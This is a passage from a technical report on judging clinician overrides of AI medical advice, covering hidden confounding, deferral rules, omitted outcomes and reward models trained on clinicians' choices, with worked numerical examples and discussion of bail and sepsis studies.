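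If some human judgments are better than outcome data, a developer might want to train on them directly. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) suggests doing this only where experts agree, and training on outcomes elsewhere.

Usually only one expert has decided each case, so agreement among experts has to be inferred. One way is to train a model to predict the experts' decisions and look for cases where it is very confident. Influence functions, which estimate how much a prediction depends on particular training examples, can then show whether that confidence comes from many experts or from one or two. If it comes from many, the predicted decision is used as the training label. These predicted decisions can also fill gaps left by selective labels, because a type of case that every expert turns away never produces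 an outcome. On child-welfare data, a model trained this way was more precise on a group of high-risk cases that the usual outcome label had missed.

The method assumes that experts who agree are right. De-Arteaga and colleagues warn that they may instead share a bias or a mistaken belief, and that the data can't show whether they do.

It also can't recover the kind of private information in Case A. Every doctor might agree to withhold the treatment from someone with the contraindication, but the record doesn't show who has it. A model of the doctors would predict an 80% chance of treatment for all 1,000 patients, so the method would have no agreement to learn from. The method captures how experts interpret the recorded facts, which is useful but different from recovering facts missing from the record.

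### Leaving uncertain cases to the human

A system can also withhold advice when hidden confounding leaves the better action in doubt. A simple version uses the sensitivity parameter Λ, which limits how much private information may shift the odds of treatment. For each record, the analyst computes the best and worst average outcome each action could have under that limit. The system recommends an action only if that action's worst case is better than the other's best case, and otherwise defers to the human.

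For the 1,000 patients, this gives the following results.

| Λ | Success rate if everyone is treated | Success rate if nobody is treated | What the system does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% to 91% | 36% to 76% | Recommends treatment |
| 6 | 80% to 92% | 20% to 87% | Defers to the doctor |

The switch comes at a Λ of 4. *Quantifying Ignorance in Individual-Level Causal-Effect Estimates under Hidden Confounding* (2021) proposed nearly the same rule, withholding a recommendation when the range for the treatment's effect includes zero, and Gutman and colleagues allow for it in their framework for clinical recommendations. *A Causal Target for Learning to Defer Under Hidden Confounding* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes the switch gradual, so the system becomes more likely to defer as the two ranges overlap more.

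Comparing only the two actions leaves out how well doctors do when they choose for themselves. In Case A, treating everyone is better than treating nobody, but letting the doctors decide is better than either. *When to Act and When to Ask* (Ghoummaid and Shalit, 2024) therefore gives deferral its own penalty. The penalty for recommending an action is the most that patients could lose by not getting the alternative. The penalty for deferring depends on how the experts' patients actually fared compared with the worst case for the action the expert rejected. The system learns to pick the option with the lowest penalty for each record. The paper proves that this can produce better decisions than the model or the expert alone, and reports gains over earlier methods on synthetic and partly synthetic data.

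Someone still has to choose Λ. With the simple rule, an analyst who sets it to 2 when Case A is true will recommend treatment for everyone, and if the doctors comply, the success rate will fall from 84% to 80%. An analyst who sets it to 6 when Case B is true will defer, and the success rate will stay at 84% when it could have been 88%.

Deferral also depends on the human having good judgment. The outcomes in the training data reflect the decisions of the doctors who worked there at the time. A court that sent its uncertain cases to its worse bail judges would mostly add noise to its decisions.

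### Recorded traces of an unrecorded fact

Sometimes the record contains a proxy, a variable correlated with U. For example, pharmacy data might show which heart-failure patients missed a refill. Suppose 80% of patients who have stopped their tablets miss a refill, and 10% of the others do. If 45% of the overridden patients missed a refill, half of them must have stopped their tablets, because 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 10% = 45%. The analyst can't tell which patients stopped, but knowing the proportion may be enough to correct an average.

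The calculation works only because the two groups miss refills at different rates. If the rates were equal, the proxy would carry no information about who had stopped. Each group's rate must also be the same whether or not the doctor overrode the advice. The analyst has to know both rates, which is difficult when nobody recorded who stopped. Proximal methods avoid this last problem by using two proxies that are related only through the hidden fact, so that each helps to calibrate the other.

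*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (Venkatesh and Malikopoulos, 2025) applies the idea to estimating rewards, using a patient's previous and current recorded condition as the proxies. The requirement that the rates differ becomes a requirement that certain matrices of probabilities be invertible, so that the analyst can work backwards from the record to the hidden fact. The hidden fact must also persist, because if it changed at random every hour, the previous hour's record would contain no information about it.

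They tested the method on a simulated intensive care patient with four recorded levels of severity and a hidden risk profile, high or low. The resulting treatment policy earned only about 1.4% more reward than one that ignored the confounding, and the learned model predicted the patient's course better over several hours. The example doesn't seem to meet the method's own conditions, because four levels of severity and two risk profiles make eight possible states, and a record with four possible values can't fully distinguish them.

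Real proxies for the private information also have to exist. A long-standing condition such as frailty probably leaves many traces in a chart, but a remark the patient made for the first time this morning may leave none.

### Asking for the reason

The hospital could ask doctors for a reason whenever they override the AI, or extract reasons from their notes. Either would help separate private information from the other causes of deviation, which Singh and colleagues would otherwise have to infer from patterns.

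People leave a lot out, though. The advisers at Georgia State held 5,269 meetings and wrote 1,888 optional comments, and Schechtman and colleagues point out that these contain only what the advisers chose to document. A form may also have no place to record what happened. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) asked 24 intensive care clinicians to think aloud while using an interactive tool that showed real sepsis cases and the AI Clinician's recommendations. Many followed one part of a recommendation and changed or delayed another. A database that labels each decision "followed" or "overrode" would lose these partial responses.

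People who write down their reasons after deciding are also partly defending the decision. "Contraindication" will look better in a later review than "I wasn't sure" or "the clinic was running late". If the patient has already got worse by the time the doctor fills in the form, hindsight may also affect the answer. Even an honest reason shows only what the doctor believed. In Case B, the doctors could sincerely write on all 200 forms that the patient was too frail for the treatment and still be wrong.

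Asking only about overrides also creates a problem for the analysis. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 patients are frail, and doctors withhold the treatment from 200 of them and treat the other 100. The word "frail" then appears in 200 records, all of untreated patients. The records don't distinguish the other 100, who could show how frail people fare on the treatment, from patients who aren't frail. It would be better to ask about frailty for every patient, or for a random sample, before the recommendation appears.

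Adding a reliable reason to the record changes what the model estimates. The old model in Case A estimates which action is best on average for patients with chart X, while a model that is also given the contraindication estimates which is best for those who have it. The new model's success would therefore not show that the old one ranked the actions wrongly.

The new model is also useless at the bedside if the doctor enters the contraindication only after seeing the advice. AIhub's *counterfactual predictions under runtime confounding* (2021) describes a related situation, in which the training data include every confounder but the model can't use all of them when it makes a prediction. The proposed solution is to use the full data to remove the bias during training, and then to build a model that needs only the facts available at the time. If another hospital had treated patients with the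 contraindication and found that 40% did well, the developer could combine the two groups in the right proportions:

0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80%

The model would then score the treatment at 80% from the chart alone, instead of the misleading 90%. It still couldn't identify the patients with the contraindication, so the doctors would be right to keep overriding it for those 200.

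## Does the recorded outcome capture what the human was trying to achieve?

A contraindication changes the odds that a treatment will work, so adding it to the record helps a model. A doctor may also have private information about the patient's aims, which doesn't change those odds. For example, a patient might refuse a treatment that would probably prolong their life because they would spend much of the extra time in hospital. A doctor who acts on this information can appear to have made a mistake, even if the analyst estimates the effect of the treatment perfectly.

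### A misjudgment and a refusal can look the same

Take the 1,000 patients with identical records again, and let "doing well" mean being alive after ninety days. Doctors treat 800 patients, of whom 720 survive, and override the AI for 200, of whom 120 survive. Suppose that 140 of those 200 would have survived if they had been treated. If doctors had always followed the AI, 860 patients would have survived instead of 840, so the overrides lowered survival by 2 percentage points.

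The doctors may have withheld the treatment because they wrongly thought the 200 patients were too frail for it, or because the patients refused it. Cases A and B differed in how the patients would have fared on the treatment, so a good enough experiment could distinguish them. These two explanations imply the same potential outcomes for every patient, so under either one, any valid method will show that overriding lowered survival by 10 points among the 200. That is evidence of a mistake only if the patients wanted the treatment.

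Adding the refusal to the record, as Singh and colleagues suggest for private information, would not be enough. A model that scores actions by survival would still recommend the treatment to patients whose charts say they refused it, because the treatment would help them survive. The developer would have to change the outcome (Y) as well as the record (X). Patients who move to comfort care would also distort a comparison of survival, even if the analyst knew exactly how sick they were, because survival is no longer the goal of their care.

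### How much the omitted good must be worth

An omitted payoff is something the decision-maker values that the measured outcome leaves out. Let Z be the omitted good, and let λ be the value of one unit of Z relative to one unit of Y. The overrides are better overall if

λ × (gain in Z) > loss in Y

Suppose 130 of the 200 untreated patients spend most of the ninety days at home, and only 30 would have done so on the treatment. The overrides then result in 100 more patients at home and 20 fewer survivors. They are worthwhile if being at home is worth more than a fifth as much as surviving to day ninety. A patient who valued it at exactly a fifth would accept a 20-point lower chance of survival in return for the certainty of being at home.

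| Extra patients at home because of the overrides | Value of being at home at which the overrides break even (survival = 1) |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2 |
| 40 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 |

The hospital could survey its patients to estimate λ, but the average could be misleading. If patients on average valued being at home a tenth as much as survival, the overrides would seem to have done more harm than good. But the 200 who refused the treatment probably care about being at home much more than the average patient. Doctors who listen to their patients will override for the ones with a high λ, so the overridden cases are selected on patients' aims as well as on facts.

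Recorded outcomes can also omit important payoffs in sepsis treatment. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) describes an AI that estimates in-hospital mortality under twelve combinations of fluid and vasopressor treatment. Two plans with the same estimated mortality look equally good, even if one would leave survivors much weaker. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) instead learns a reward from clinical notes. The resulting policy performed about as well on mortality as policies trained on outcomes, but had stronger associations with recovery and used less intensive treatment. These are associations in patient records, so private information could bias them, but they suggest that mortality alone can miss important differences between policies.

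*medR* (2026) warns that maximising survival alone may move patients away from wellbeing. The paper leaves mortality out of the reward but uses mortality to judge the policies that the reward produces. This moves the problem from training to validation, because a policy that improved wellbeing without changing survival would score no better.

### Why bail is an unusually clear case

The bail studies avoid much of this difficulty because the law gives judges a single aim, preventing misconduct. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, for example, judges may not detain someone for refusing to admit guilt.

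A judge could still care more about some kinds of misconduct than others, and tolerate missed court dates to prevent violence. Angelova and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis counting only missed court dates, then only new arrests, then only arrests for violent crimes, and got similar results each time. When they weighted offences by their estimated cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm, compared with 90% in the main analysis.

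They also checked whether judges were sacrificing accuracy for racial fairness. About a third of judges released white and non-white defendants with the same potential for misconduct at more similar rates than the algorithm did. But the judges who beat the algorithm on accuracy also tended to beat it on fairness, so concern for fairness is unlikely to explain the other judges' poor results.

Finally, Angelova and colleagues divided defendants by race, age, education and the severity of the charge. In every subgroup, at least 74% of judges did worse than the algorithm. If a judge's only extra aim were to spare young people from jail, comparing young defendants only with each other would remove most of its effect. The check is less useful for an aim that favors some defendants within each subgroup, such as those who would lose their jobs. Angelova and colleagues acknowledge that a judge with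 an unlawful aim could fall short of the legal mandate without misjudging anyone's risk.

Even with a single aim, the definition of the outcome can change which policy looks better. Releasing everyone would lower the misconduct rate among released defendants from 15.9% to 14.7%. But the judges released only 83% of defendants, so releasing everyone would raise the share of all defendants who commit misconduct from about 13.2% to 14.7%.

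Neither figure includes the benefit of release to the defendants themselves. Angelova and colleagues estimate that releasing everyone would free about 1,950 more people a year and generate about $58 million in earnings and government benefits. Following the algorithm at the judges' existing release rates would prevent about 300 offences a year, which they value at $2.8 million using deliberately low estimates of the cost of crime. Much of the omitted benefit cancels out when judges and the algorithm are compared at the same release rate, because both jail the same number of people. It would still matter if the judges tended to jail people who would lose less from detention than those the algorithm would jail.

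According to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*, Rambachan accepts that replacing judges with algorithms "has ambiguous effects that depend on the policy maker's objective."

### Work with more than one aim

Few professionals have a mandate as narrow as a bail judge's. Angelova and colleagues contrast bail with sentencing and college admissions, where decision-makers can pursue several aims at once and algorithms often predict only some of them. A child-welfare worker must weigh the danger to a child against the distress that an unnecessary investigation would cause the family, and a record of later harm to children covers only the danger.

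Angelova and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li in which managers who often overrode hiring recommendations ended up with worse hires, judged mainly by how long they stayed in the job. A manager who wanted ambitious people might do worse on that measure because such people leave sooner for better jobs. This possibility doesn't show that the managers were right, but it means one would also need to check whether the hires who left early went to better jobs.

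*Position* (Kaul and Khurshid, 2026) discusses a published medical case in which treatment had several aims. An 87-year-old woman had heart failure and swollen feet, and often did not take her medicines as prescribed. OpenEvidence, an AI tool that bases its answers on clinical guidelines, suggested raising her diuretic dose and adding other drugs. Her physician had instead replaced the drug causing the swelling, lowered the diuretic dose, and switched another drug to a once-daily version.

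A simpler routine could make her more likely to take her medicines, which might improve her later health. But many patients also value taking fewer pills for its own sake. An analyst who judged the physician's plan only by hospital admissions would count the first benefit and miss the second.

### When the record measures something else

In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) point out that algorithms often predict something other than what their developers hope to learn. A recommender system, for example, predicts clicks, but its developers want to know what people prefer.

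In medicine, a surrogate endpoint is a measurement used in place of the outcome patients care about, usually because it is available sooner. Kaul and Khurshid describe how medical researchers began to worry in the 1990s that clinical trials relied too much on surrogates, such as the level of a substance in the blood. A treatment can improve the surrogate without improving the outcome. In the case of the 87-year-old, a higher dose of the diuretic might have reduced the swelling, but the drug was also worsening her low potassium.

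Their colonoscopy example shows how a surrogate outcome can make a good deviation look bad. An AI may flag every polyp it detects, but some grow too slowly to ever harm the patient. If a doctor leaves one of these alone in an elderly patient, a study that counts the polyps doctors remove will record a failure. A study of the patient's later health might find that the doctor was right.

Whether an outcome captures the goal also depends on when it is measured. Singh and colleagues give blood pressure at 30 days, the trend in BNP (a blood marker of heart strain) at 60 days, and hospitalisation within 90 days as examples of outcomes a system could use. These give developers quick feedback, but chronic disease lasts for years. Suppose 4% of patients who have an operation die within 30 days, compared with 1% of similar patients who don't, but the operation lowers deaths over five years from 30%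 to 20%. A surgeon who overrides a recommendation to operate will look right after 30 days and wrong after five years. A patient who mainly wants to live long enough to attend a wedding next month may still agree with the surgeon.

The recorded outcome may also depend on how closely people are watched. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* explains that random errors in a recorded outcome can leave a causal estimate unbiased, but that the difference between committing a crime and being arrested for one is not random. Suppose 20 of 100 defendants from a heavily policed neighbourhood would commit a crime if released, and police would arrest half of them. In a lightly policed neighbourhood, 30 of 100 would commit a crime, and police would arrest a fifth of them. Arrest records would then show 10 offenders in the first group and 6 in the second, even though more people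 in the second group would commit a crime.

| | Heavily policed | Lightly policed |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 100 | 100 |
| Would commit a crime | 20 | 30 |
| Would be arrested for it | 10 | 6 |

An algorithm trained on arrests will recommend releasing the defendants from the lightly policed neighbourhood. A judge who releases the other group instead will have 10 arrests on record rather than 6, but the released defendants will commit 10 fewer crimes. Assigning defendants to judges at random wouldn't correct this error, because it would accurately measure the effect on arrests, not on crimes.

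### Outcomes that go missing

Some outcomes never reach the analyst because people move, change insurers or go to another hospital. Kaul and Khurshid concede that medical databases are often fragmented. US law requires electronic health records to use standard formats, but hospitals that use the same format can still record things in ways that are hard to combine.

Missing outcomes are especially misleading when the deviation affects which outcomes are missing. In the heart-failure example, a nurse practitioner who is unsure about starting a drug refers the patient to a cardiologist instead of following the AI. Suppose 30% of patients are hospitalized either way, but half of the admissions among referred patients are at the cardiologist's hospital. If the analyst has no data from that hospital, the admission rate will appear to be 15% after a referral and 30% otherwise. The referrals will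 seem to have halved admissions, even though they only changed where some patients were admitted.

The bias can also go the other way. Of the 200 overridden patients, 120 did well and 80 did badly. Suppose everyone who did badly comes back for a follow-up visit, but only half of those who did well do. An analyst who studies only the patients who came back will find that 60 of 140 did well, or 43% instead of the true 60%.

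Randomisation doesn't prevent bias from missing patients, because they go missing after it. Kaul and Khurshid list dropout among the problems that can undermine a randomised trial. If showing doctors the advice changes how many patients they refer elsewhere, the two groups will lose different kinds of patients, even though the groups were alike at the start.

The analyst can calculate how much the missing outcomes could matter. If 40 of the 200 patients have no recorded outcome and 110 of the other 160 did well, the true success rate is between 55% and 75%. Staff could narrow this range by tracing a random 20 of the missing 40, whose outcomes would be a fair guide to the rest. Linking records across hospitals would also help. Kaul and Khurshid point to CRITICAL, a dataset of about 400,000 critical care patients that includes their care before and after intensive care.

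Slow decline is harder to find in the records because there may be no event to look up. A patient can gradually lose the strength to climb stairs without ever going to hospital, and a chart that lists only admissions and deaths will look the same as if the patient had stayed fit. Doctors may also record a decline only when the patient comes in for another reason, so patients with more appointments will seem to decline more. To compare overridden patients with the others fairly, the hospital would need to ask both groups the same questions at the same intervals, whether or not they seek care.

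### Naming the outcome in the verdict

A validation result therefore applies only to the outcome measured and the period covered. For the 1,000 patients, the hospital would find that the overrides lowered ninety-day survival by 2 points. To call the overrides mistakes, it would also have to claim that nothing the patients gained was worth that loss.

This reasoning could let doctors excuse any bad result by appealing to a benefit that nobody measured, and some unmeasured aims, such as a doctor's wish to avoid blame, are poor excuses. To reduce this risk, the hospital can ask doctors and patients which outcomes matter before anyone sees the results, then measure as many of those outcomes as possible. If the overrides do worse on all of them, anyone who still defends the overrides would have to say what else they achieved and how much it was worth. If the results are mixed, the hospital can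 publish the break-even value of λ. Someone who values being at home half as much as ninety-day survival could then accept the 2-point loss and still conclude that the doctors were right.

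## What happens when outcomes are used to train or check the reward model?

A developer who has chosen an outcome can train the reward model to predict it, so that the model's score for an action is the success rate among similar patients who received it. Alternatively, the developer can train the model on clinicians' choices and hold back the outcomes to check it. Singh and colleagues, who work at a company called Altitude, propose the second approach. They developed their framework while working on a live system that advises clinicians on chronic disease, and have not yet reported any validation of the framework.

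### Learning from overrides

Singh and colleagues treat each override as a preference pair, meaning that the clinician preferred some action a′ to the recommended action r for this patient. Developers of chatbots train reward models on similar pairs, in which a person picks the better of two answers. If R(X, a) is the model's score for action a given the record X, the probability that the clinician prefers a′ is

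P(a′ preferred to r) = σ(β × [R(X, a′) − R(X, r)])

where σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−z) turns any number into a probability. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the clinicians' choices. In the full version, the score also depends on the organisation, including how insurers pay it.

The number β reflects how capable the clinician is in the relevant area of medicine:

β = β₀ + β₁ × κ

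Here κ runs from 0 to 1. Suppose β₀ is 0.5, β₁ is 2.5, and one action scores 1 point higher than the other. A clinician with a κ of 0.2 would prefer the better action 73% of the time, and one with a κ of 1 would prefer it 95% of the time.

Training also gives more weight to choices by clinicians with a high β. Without this weighting, the model could learn to drop good advice that many clinicians find difficult, a problem Singh and colleagues call suppression bias. In their example, 35 of 50 clinicians override a correct recommendation because they lack the skill to carry it out. If their choices each have a weight of 1, and those of the 15 capable clinicians who accept it each have a weight of 3, the total is 45 to 35 in favour of the recommendation.

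Overrides have five possible causes in this framework, and only one of them should directly change the reward model.

| Cause of the override | What the developer updates |
|---|---|
| Context: the clinician has private information | The record |
| Judgement: the clinician has the same information and disagrees | The reward model |
| Workflow: there is no time, staff or equipment | Nothing; the case is left out |
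| Protocol: a local rule requires something else | The description of the organisation |
| Capability: the clinician lacks the skill or confidence | The estimate of the clinician's capability |

Nobody observes κ, so the method alternates between two estimates. It first holds the reward model fixed and rates each clinician by how well the model predicts their choices. It then holds those ratings fixed, retrains the reward model with the new weights, and repeats both steps.

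A clinician who acts on private information is hard to predict from the record, so this procedure could wrongly rate that clinician as less capable. Dr Quinn, who never overrides the AI, would always match a model that favours treatment, while Dr Price, who overrides the AI for 20% of patients, would match the model 80% of the time. The method would therefore rate Quinn as more capable. But in Case A, where Price's overrides are for patients with an unrecorded contraindication, 84% of Price's patients do well, compared with 80% of Quinn's.

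Correctly labelling Price's overrides as "context" would prevent this. But Singh and colleagues have to infer the labels, and they say an override that occurs only in particular cases suggests either context or judgement. The developer most needs to separate these two causes, because context should lead to a change in the record and judgement to a change in the reward model.

### A bad score can pass the outcome check

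Singh and colleagues recognise that their method is circular, since it learns a reward model from clinicians and rates those clinicians by how well they agree with the model. It could therefore learn a bias that the clinicians share. To check for this, they test the finished model on held-out cases and reject it if the actions it favours are associated with worse outcomes. They then train again with stronger initial assumptions about which clinicians are capable.

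In Case A, a reward model trained to predict outcomes would score treatment at 90% and no treatment at 60%, although the true averages are again 80% and 76%. It would rank the two actions correctly but overestimate the advantage of treatment as 30 percentage points instead of 4.

The model would pass Singh and colleagues' check because held-out records from the same doctors contain the same error. Patients who received the action the model scores highest did much better than the others, but making doctors follow the model would lower the success rate from 84% to 80%.

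Exaggerating the benefit can also lead to the wrong recommendation. Suppose patients consider the side effects of treatment as bad as a 10-point drop in their chance of doing well. After subtracting those 10 points, treatment is ahead by 80 to 60 on the model's scores but behind by 70 to 76 on the true averages.

### A good model can fail it

Suppose another 1,000 patients have identical records, but half of them look sicker in person. Treatment raises every patient's chance of doing well by 10 percentage points, and doctors mostly give it to the sicker half.

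| | Sicker patients | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| Number of patients | 500 | 500 |
| Number treated | 400 | 100 |
| Share who do well if treated | 50% | 90% |
| Share who do well if untreated | 40% | 80% |

Of the 500 treated patients, 290 (58%) do well, compared with 360 (72%) of the 500 untreated patients. A reward model that favours treatment is right for every patient in the table, and following it would raise the overall success rate from 65% to 70%. The check would reject this model because treated patients do worse overall. It would pass a model that favours withholding treatment, although following that model would lower the success rate to 60%.

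Singh and colleagues keep outcomes out of the training objective so that the two sources of evidence stay separate. But a developer who keeps retraining until a model passes the outcome check is still using outcomes to select the model, and in this example would select the wrong one.

The paper warns that the check depends on causal attribution, which observational data do not automatically provide. It calls for propensity scores, inverse probability weighting and related methods but does not develop them. These methods have nothing to adjust for here because the records are identical.

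Nor would more data help, although Singh and colleagues estimate that 50 clinicians could generate 500,000 to 750,000 interactions in six months.

### Advice that nobody sees any more

Once the model is in use, it also affects the data available for correcting it. Singh and colleagues describe an organisation whose clinicians have learned to refer too few patients to cardiologists. When these clinicians override the system's advice to refer, the reward model lowers its score for referrals, and the system recommends them less often. Eventually the system recommends so few referrals that clinicians rarely override it. Patients who needed a cardiologist get worse, but their records look like ordinary worsening heart disease.

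Singh and colleagues call this the no-self-correction problem. The override rate is low, the reward model is consistent with the clinicians' choices, and the capability estimates have settled, all of which would normally be good signs. Elsewhere, they treat low override rates among clinicians of all abilities as a sign that the system is working, so a developer following that measure could miss the failure.

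Evidence can also disappear when doctors follow the model's recommendations. If the hospital in Case A treats all 1,000 patients, 800 do well, and retraining on the new records corrects the score for treatment from 90% to 80%. But the new records include no untreated patients, so the score for no treatment stays at the 60% learned from old records. The new records also don't show which 200 patients would have done better untreated. The model still recommends treatment for everyone, now with an apparent advantage of 20 points.

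Singh and colleagues suggest detecting wrongly dropped advice by occasionally showing low-scoring recommendations, comparing the system with guidelines, and tracking what it has stopped recommending. The comparison with guidelines needs no new outcome data, but guidelines may not cover the patients in question.

### The case for using outcomes

Kaul and Khurshid argue that medical AI already relies too much on experts and too little on outcomes. A developer might prefer this approach because using outcomes can go wrong in so many ways. Doctors spend years in residency watching what happens to the patients they treat, but most of the medical models Kaul and Khurshid surveyed learned from text such as publications and guidelines. Among the general-purpose models in the survey, only small ones trained on health records learned from treatments paired with outcomes.

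Their main objection to expert opinion is that it limits what a model can learn and what an evaluation can recognise. If the correct answer is whatever clinicians say, a model loses marks when it gives a better answer than theirs. Clinicians also have limited opportunities to learn which treatment works best, because they never see how a patient would have done on the alternative.

Kaul and Khurshid use HealthBench, a test that judges a chatbot's answers by clinicians' criteria, to show that agreement between graders can establish little about how accurate they are. GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, grades the answers, and OpenAI reported that it agreed with clinicians about as well as they agreed with each other. On 5,105 judgements about factual accuracy, GPT-4.1 and both clinicians agreed 66.2% of the time. These judgements could mean that GPT-4.1 was right 66.2% of the time and the clinicians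 about 88%, or equally that GPT-4.1 was always right and the clinicians were right 78.5% of the time.

Experts' grades of answers may not capture what those experts would do in practice. Kaul and Khurshid found that about 86% of the clinical criteria in a later version of the test came directly from guidelines or similar documents. Studies usually find that actual care follows guidelines only 55% to 60% of the time. Some departures from guidelines are probably due to outdated knowledge, but some may reflect what doctors notice about individual patients.

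These are good reasons to want outcome data, but an observational database has the same gap as the clinicians' experience. It contains many more patients than any doctor will see, but only one outcome for each. It also leaves out things the doctors knew. In Case A, the doctors could say that 200 patients should not have the treatment, while a model trained on the patients' outcomes would recommend it to all of them.

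Kaul and Khurshid want developers to use randomised experiments as well as observational databases. Only the experiments would remove the confounding in these examples. In Case B, where the doctors worried needlessly about frailty, training on the observational outcomes would produce better recommendations than copying the doctors. But the data would be the same as in Case A, so the developer could not tell that training on outcomes had worked.

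### Preferences can be confounded too

Training on clinicians' choices doesn't avoid confounding, because clinicians differ in both their preferences and the cases they see. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, study this problem in chatbots, where users often write a question and then choose between two answers. A medical expert may ask about obscure topics and prefer technical answers, so a reward model could learn that obscure questions need technical answers, even when a layperson asks them.

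Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested this with a public dataset in which some questions were meant to elicit helpful answers and others to provoke harmful ones. An earlier team had added two artificial labels to every pair of answers, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. These labels let Kobalczyk and van der Schaar control how often people with each goal judged each type of question.

When each goal appeared with only one type of question in the training data, three reward models did well on new examples of the same combinations. On the reverse combinations, all three were right just under 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. Accuracy improved as the training data included more of the reverse combinations. A model trained to discard information that revealed the person's goal did best, especially when confounding was strong.

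The models in this experiment were given each person's goal, which a hospital usually does not know. Suppose experienced doctors see the most complicated patients and also put more weight on avoiding side effects. A reward model trained on their overrides could learn that complicated patients benefit less from treatment, when in fact the doctors had different priorities. Singh and colleagues' weighting could make this error worse by giving experienced doctors more influence. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that it would amplify any bias shared by the clinicians it rates most highly.

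Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend assigning cases to judges at random, or collecting data on specific missing combinations. A hospital could cheaply do the first by sending old charts to randomly chosen doctors and asking what they would recommend. That would separate the doctors' priorities from the types of patients they usually see. But the reviewers would know only what was in the chart, so their answers could improve the model's use of the record but would contain none of the private information that made the original doctor override the advice.

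### What clinical systems did in 2026

Several recent systems for intensive care learn from survival, clinical notes or both. In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026), a language model trained to imitate doctors proposes eight combinations of fluids and vasopressors, some of which may be the same. A second model, trained on a reward of +1 for survival and −1 for death, then picks the combination with the highest estimated value, avoiding those for which its estimates differ too much.

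On 500 held-out patients, the estimated value of the system's policy was 0.214 higher than that of an estimate of the doctors' policy (95% interval 0.091 to 0.300). At a second hospital, the gain was 0.058 and the interval included zero. If we ignore the system's discounting of later rewards, a gain of 0.214 would mean about 11 fewer deaths per 100 patients, in a group where only 15 per 100 died. Pei and colleagues say that these estimates are not treatment effects or changes in mortality, and that unmeasured clinical factors may affect them.

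The estimates also appear unstable. For a policy that chose doses at random, one evaluation method gave −1.50, which is below the lowest possible value of −1, and another gave +0.40. The new system scored higher than the doctors under both methods. But both rely on the recorded variables to account for the doctors' choices, so their agreement is little evidence against confounding.

Choosing only among actions that doctors might take gives some protection against strange recommendations, but very little in Case A. A model that imitated those doctors would propose treatment 80% of the time, so eight proposals would include treatment in all but about 3 cases in a million. If the second model scored treatment at 90% and no treatment at 60%, the system would treat virtually everyone.

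*Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* describes CN-PR, a system that learns from discharge summaries. A language model rates each patient's course from 1 to 5, with the lowest two ratings for patients who died and the highest for a good recovery. The reward model learns to give higher total rewards to the better-rated courses. Three clinicians also rated 150 summaries, and they agreed with the language model about as well as with each other.

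The ratings may describe patients' recovery accurately and still be misleading about treatment, because sicker patients tend to receive more drugs and also to have worse summaries. In CN-PR, higher rewards were associated with less use of vasopressors, and the reward model penalised higher doses for less sick patients. This could mean that doctors often give too much, or it could be confounding by indication.

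The evaluation compares patients' outcomes with how far their doctors' doses were from CN-PR's recommendations, adjusting for age, illness severity and several other factors. It is open to the same objection as the evidence for the AI Clinician. If the system recommends modest doses, doctors' doses will be closest to its recommendations when patients need little treatment. A policy that chose doses at random showed no consistent association with outcomes, which makes a general flaw in the method less likely but doesn't rule out a bias towards policies that recommend lower doses. The paper acknowledges that residual confounding is possible.

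In *medR*, a language model writes reward functions as code, and the researchers choose among them partly by how well the total reward correlates with survival and stable organ function. A function that mainly measured how sick patients were could pass this test even if the treatments made no difference. The researchers then estimate the value of the resulting policies by reweighting old records. The paper's main text covers one kind of missing information, the chance that an old measurement no longer describes the patient, but it doesn't discuss unrecorded reasons for treatment.

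*On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care* (2026) reports that a system rewarded only for reducing pain learned actions associated with higher mortality up to 30 days after discharge. A reward that also included survival produced policies associated with lower mortality. These results are a good reason to worry about rewarding pain relief alone, but they don't show that the first policy would cause more deaths. Dying patients may receive more pain relief because the goal of their care has changed to comfort. The paper lists this kind of problem, called confounding by indication, among its limitations.

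### Training for the worst case

A developer can also train the reward model on the lowest value that is compatible with the data. Li and colleagues derive such a bound for situations in which hidden factors influence both actions and outcomes. For a single decision, it is

lower bound = P(a | X) × E[Y | a, X] + [1 − P(a | X)] × worst possible outcome

The first part uses the patients who received action a. The second assumes the worst outcome for everyone who didn't. For the original 1,000 patients, this gives 72% for treatment and 12% for no treatment, the same as the bounds without assumptions. In Case A, where the true average is 80%, the score of 72% is safe but the usual score of 90% is not.

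However, choosing the action with the highest bound is not always safe. In the example with the sicker patients, the bound is 29% for treatment and 36% for no treatment, so the method would withhold a treatment that helps everyone. In Case A it would choose treatment, and the success rate would fall from 84% to 80%. To avoid that drop, the hospital would also need to compare the bound with the current success rate. The bound in Case A is 72%, which does not justify replacing doctors who already achieve 84%.

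The bounds weaken as treatment involves more decisions. Suppose doctors take the action under evaluation 80% of the time at each of ten steps, and the worst result of any other action is death. Even if every patient whose doctors took that action at all ten steps survived, the method could guarantee a survival rate of only 11%, because 0.8 to the tenth power is about 0.11. Li and colleagues' algorithm beat standard ones on confounded versions of twelve Atari games, but they did not test it on patients. Limiting the strength of the private information, as in a sensitivity analysis, would tighten the bounds but add an assumption.

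A more cautious system would defer to the doctor whenever the data don't show whether replacing the doctor's action would help or harm, so it would miss the improvement available in Case B. It could still improve decisions where the evidence is clear, but private information may make such decisions a small share of the total.

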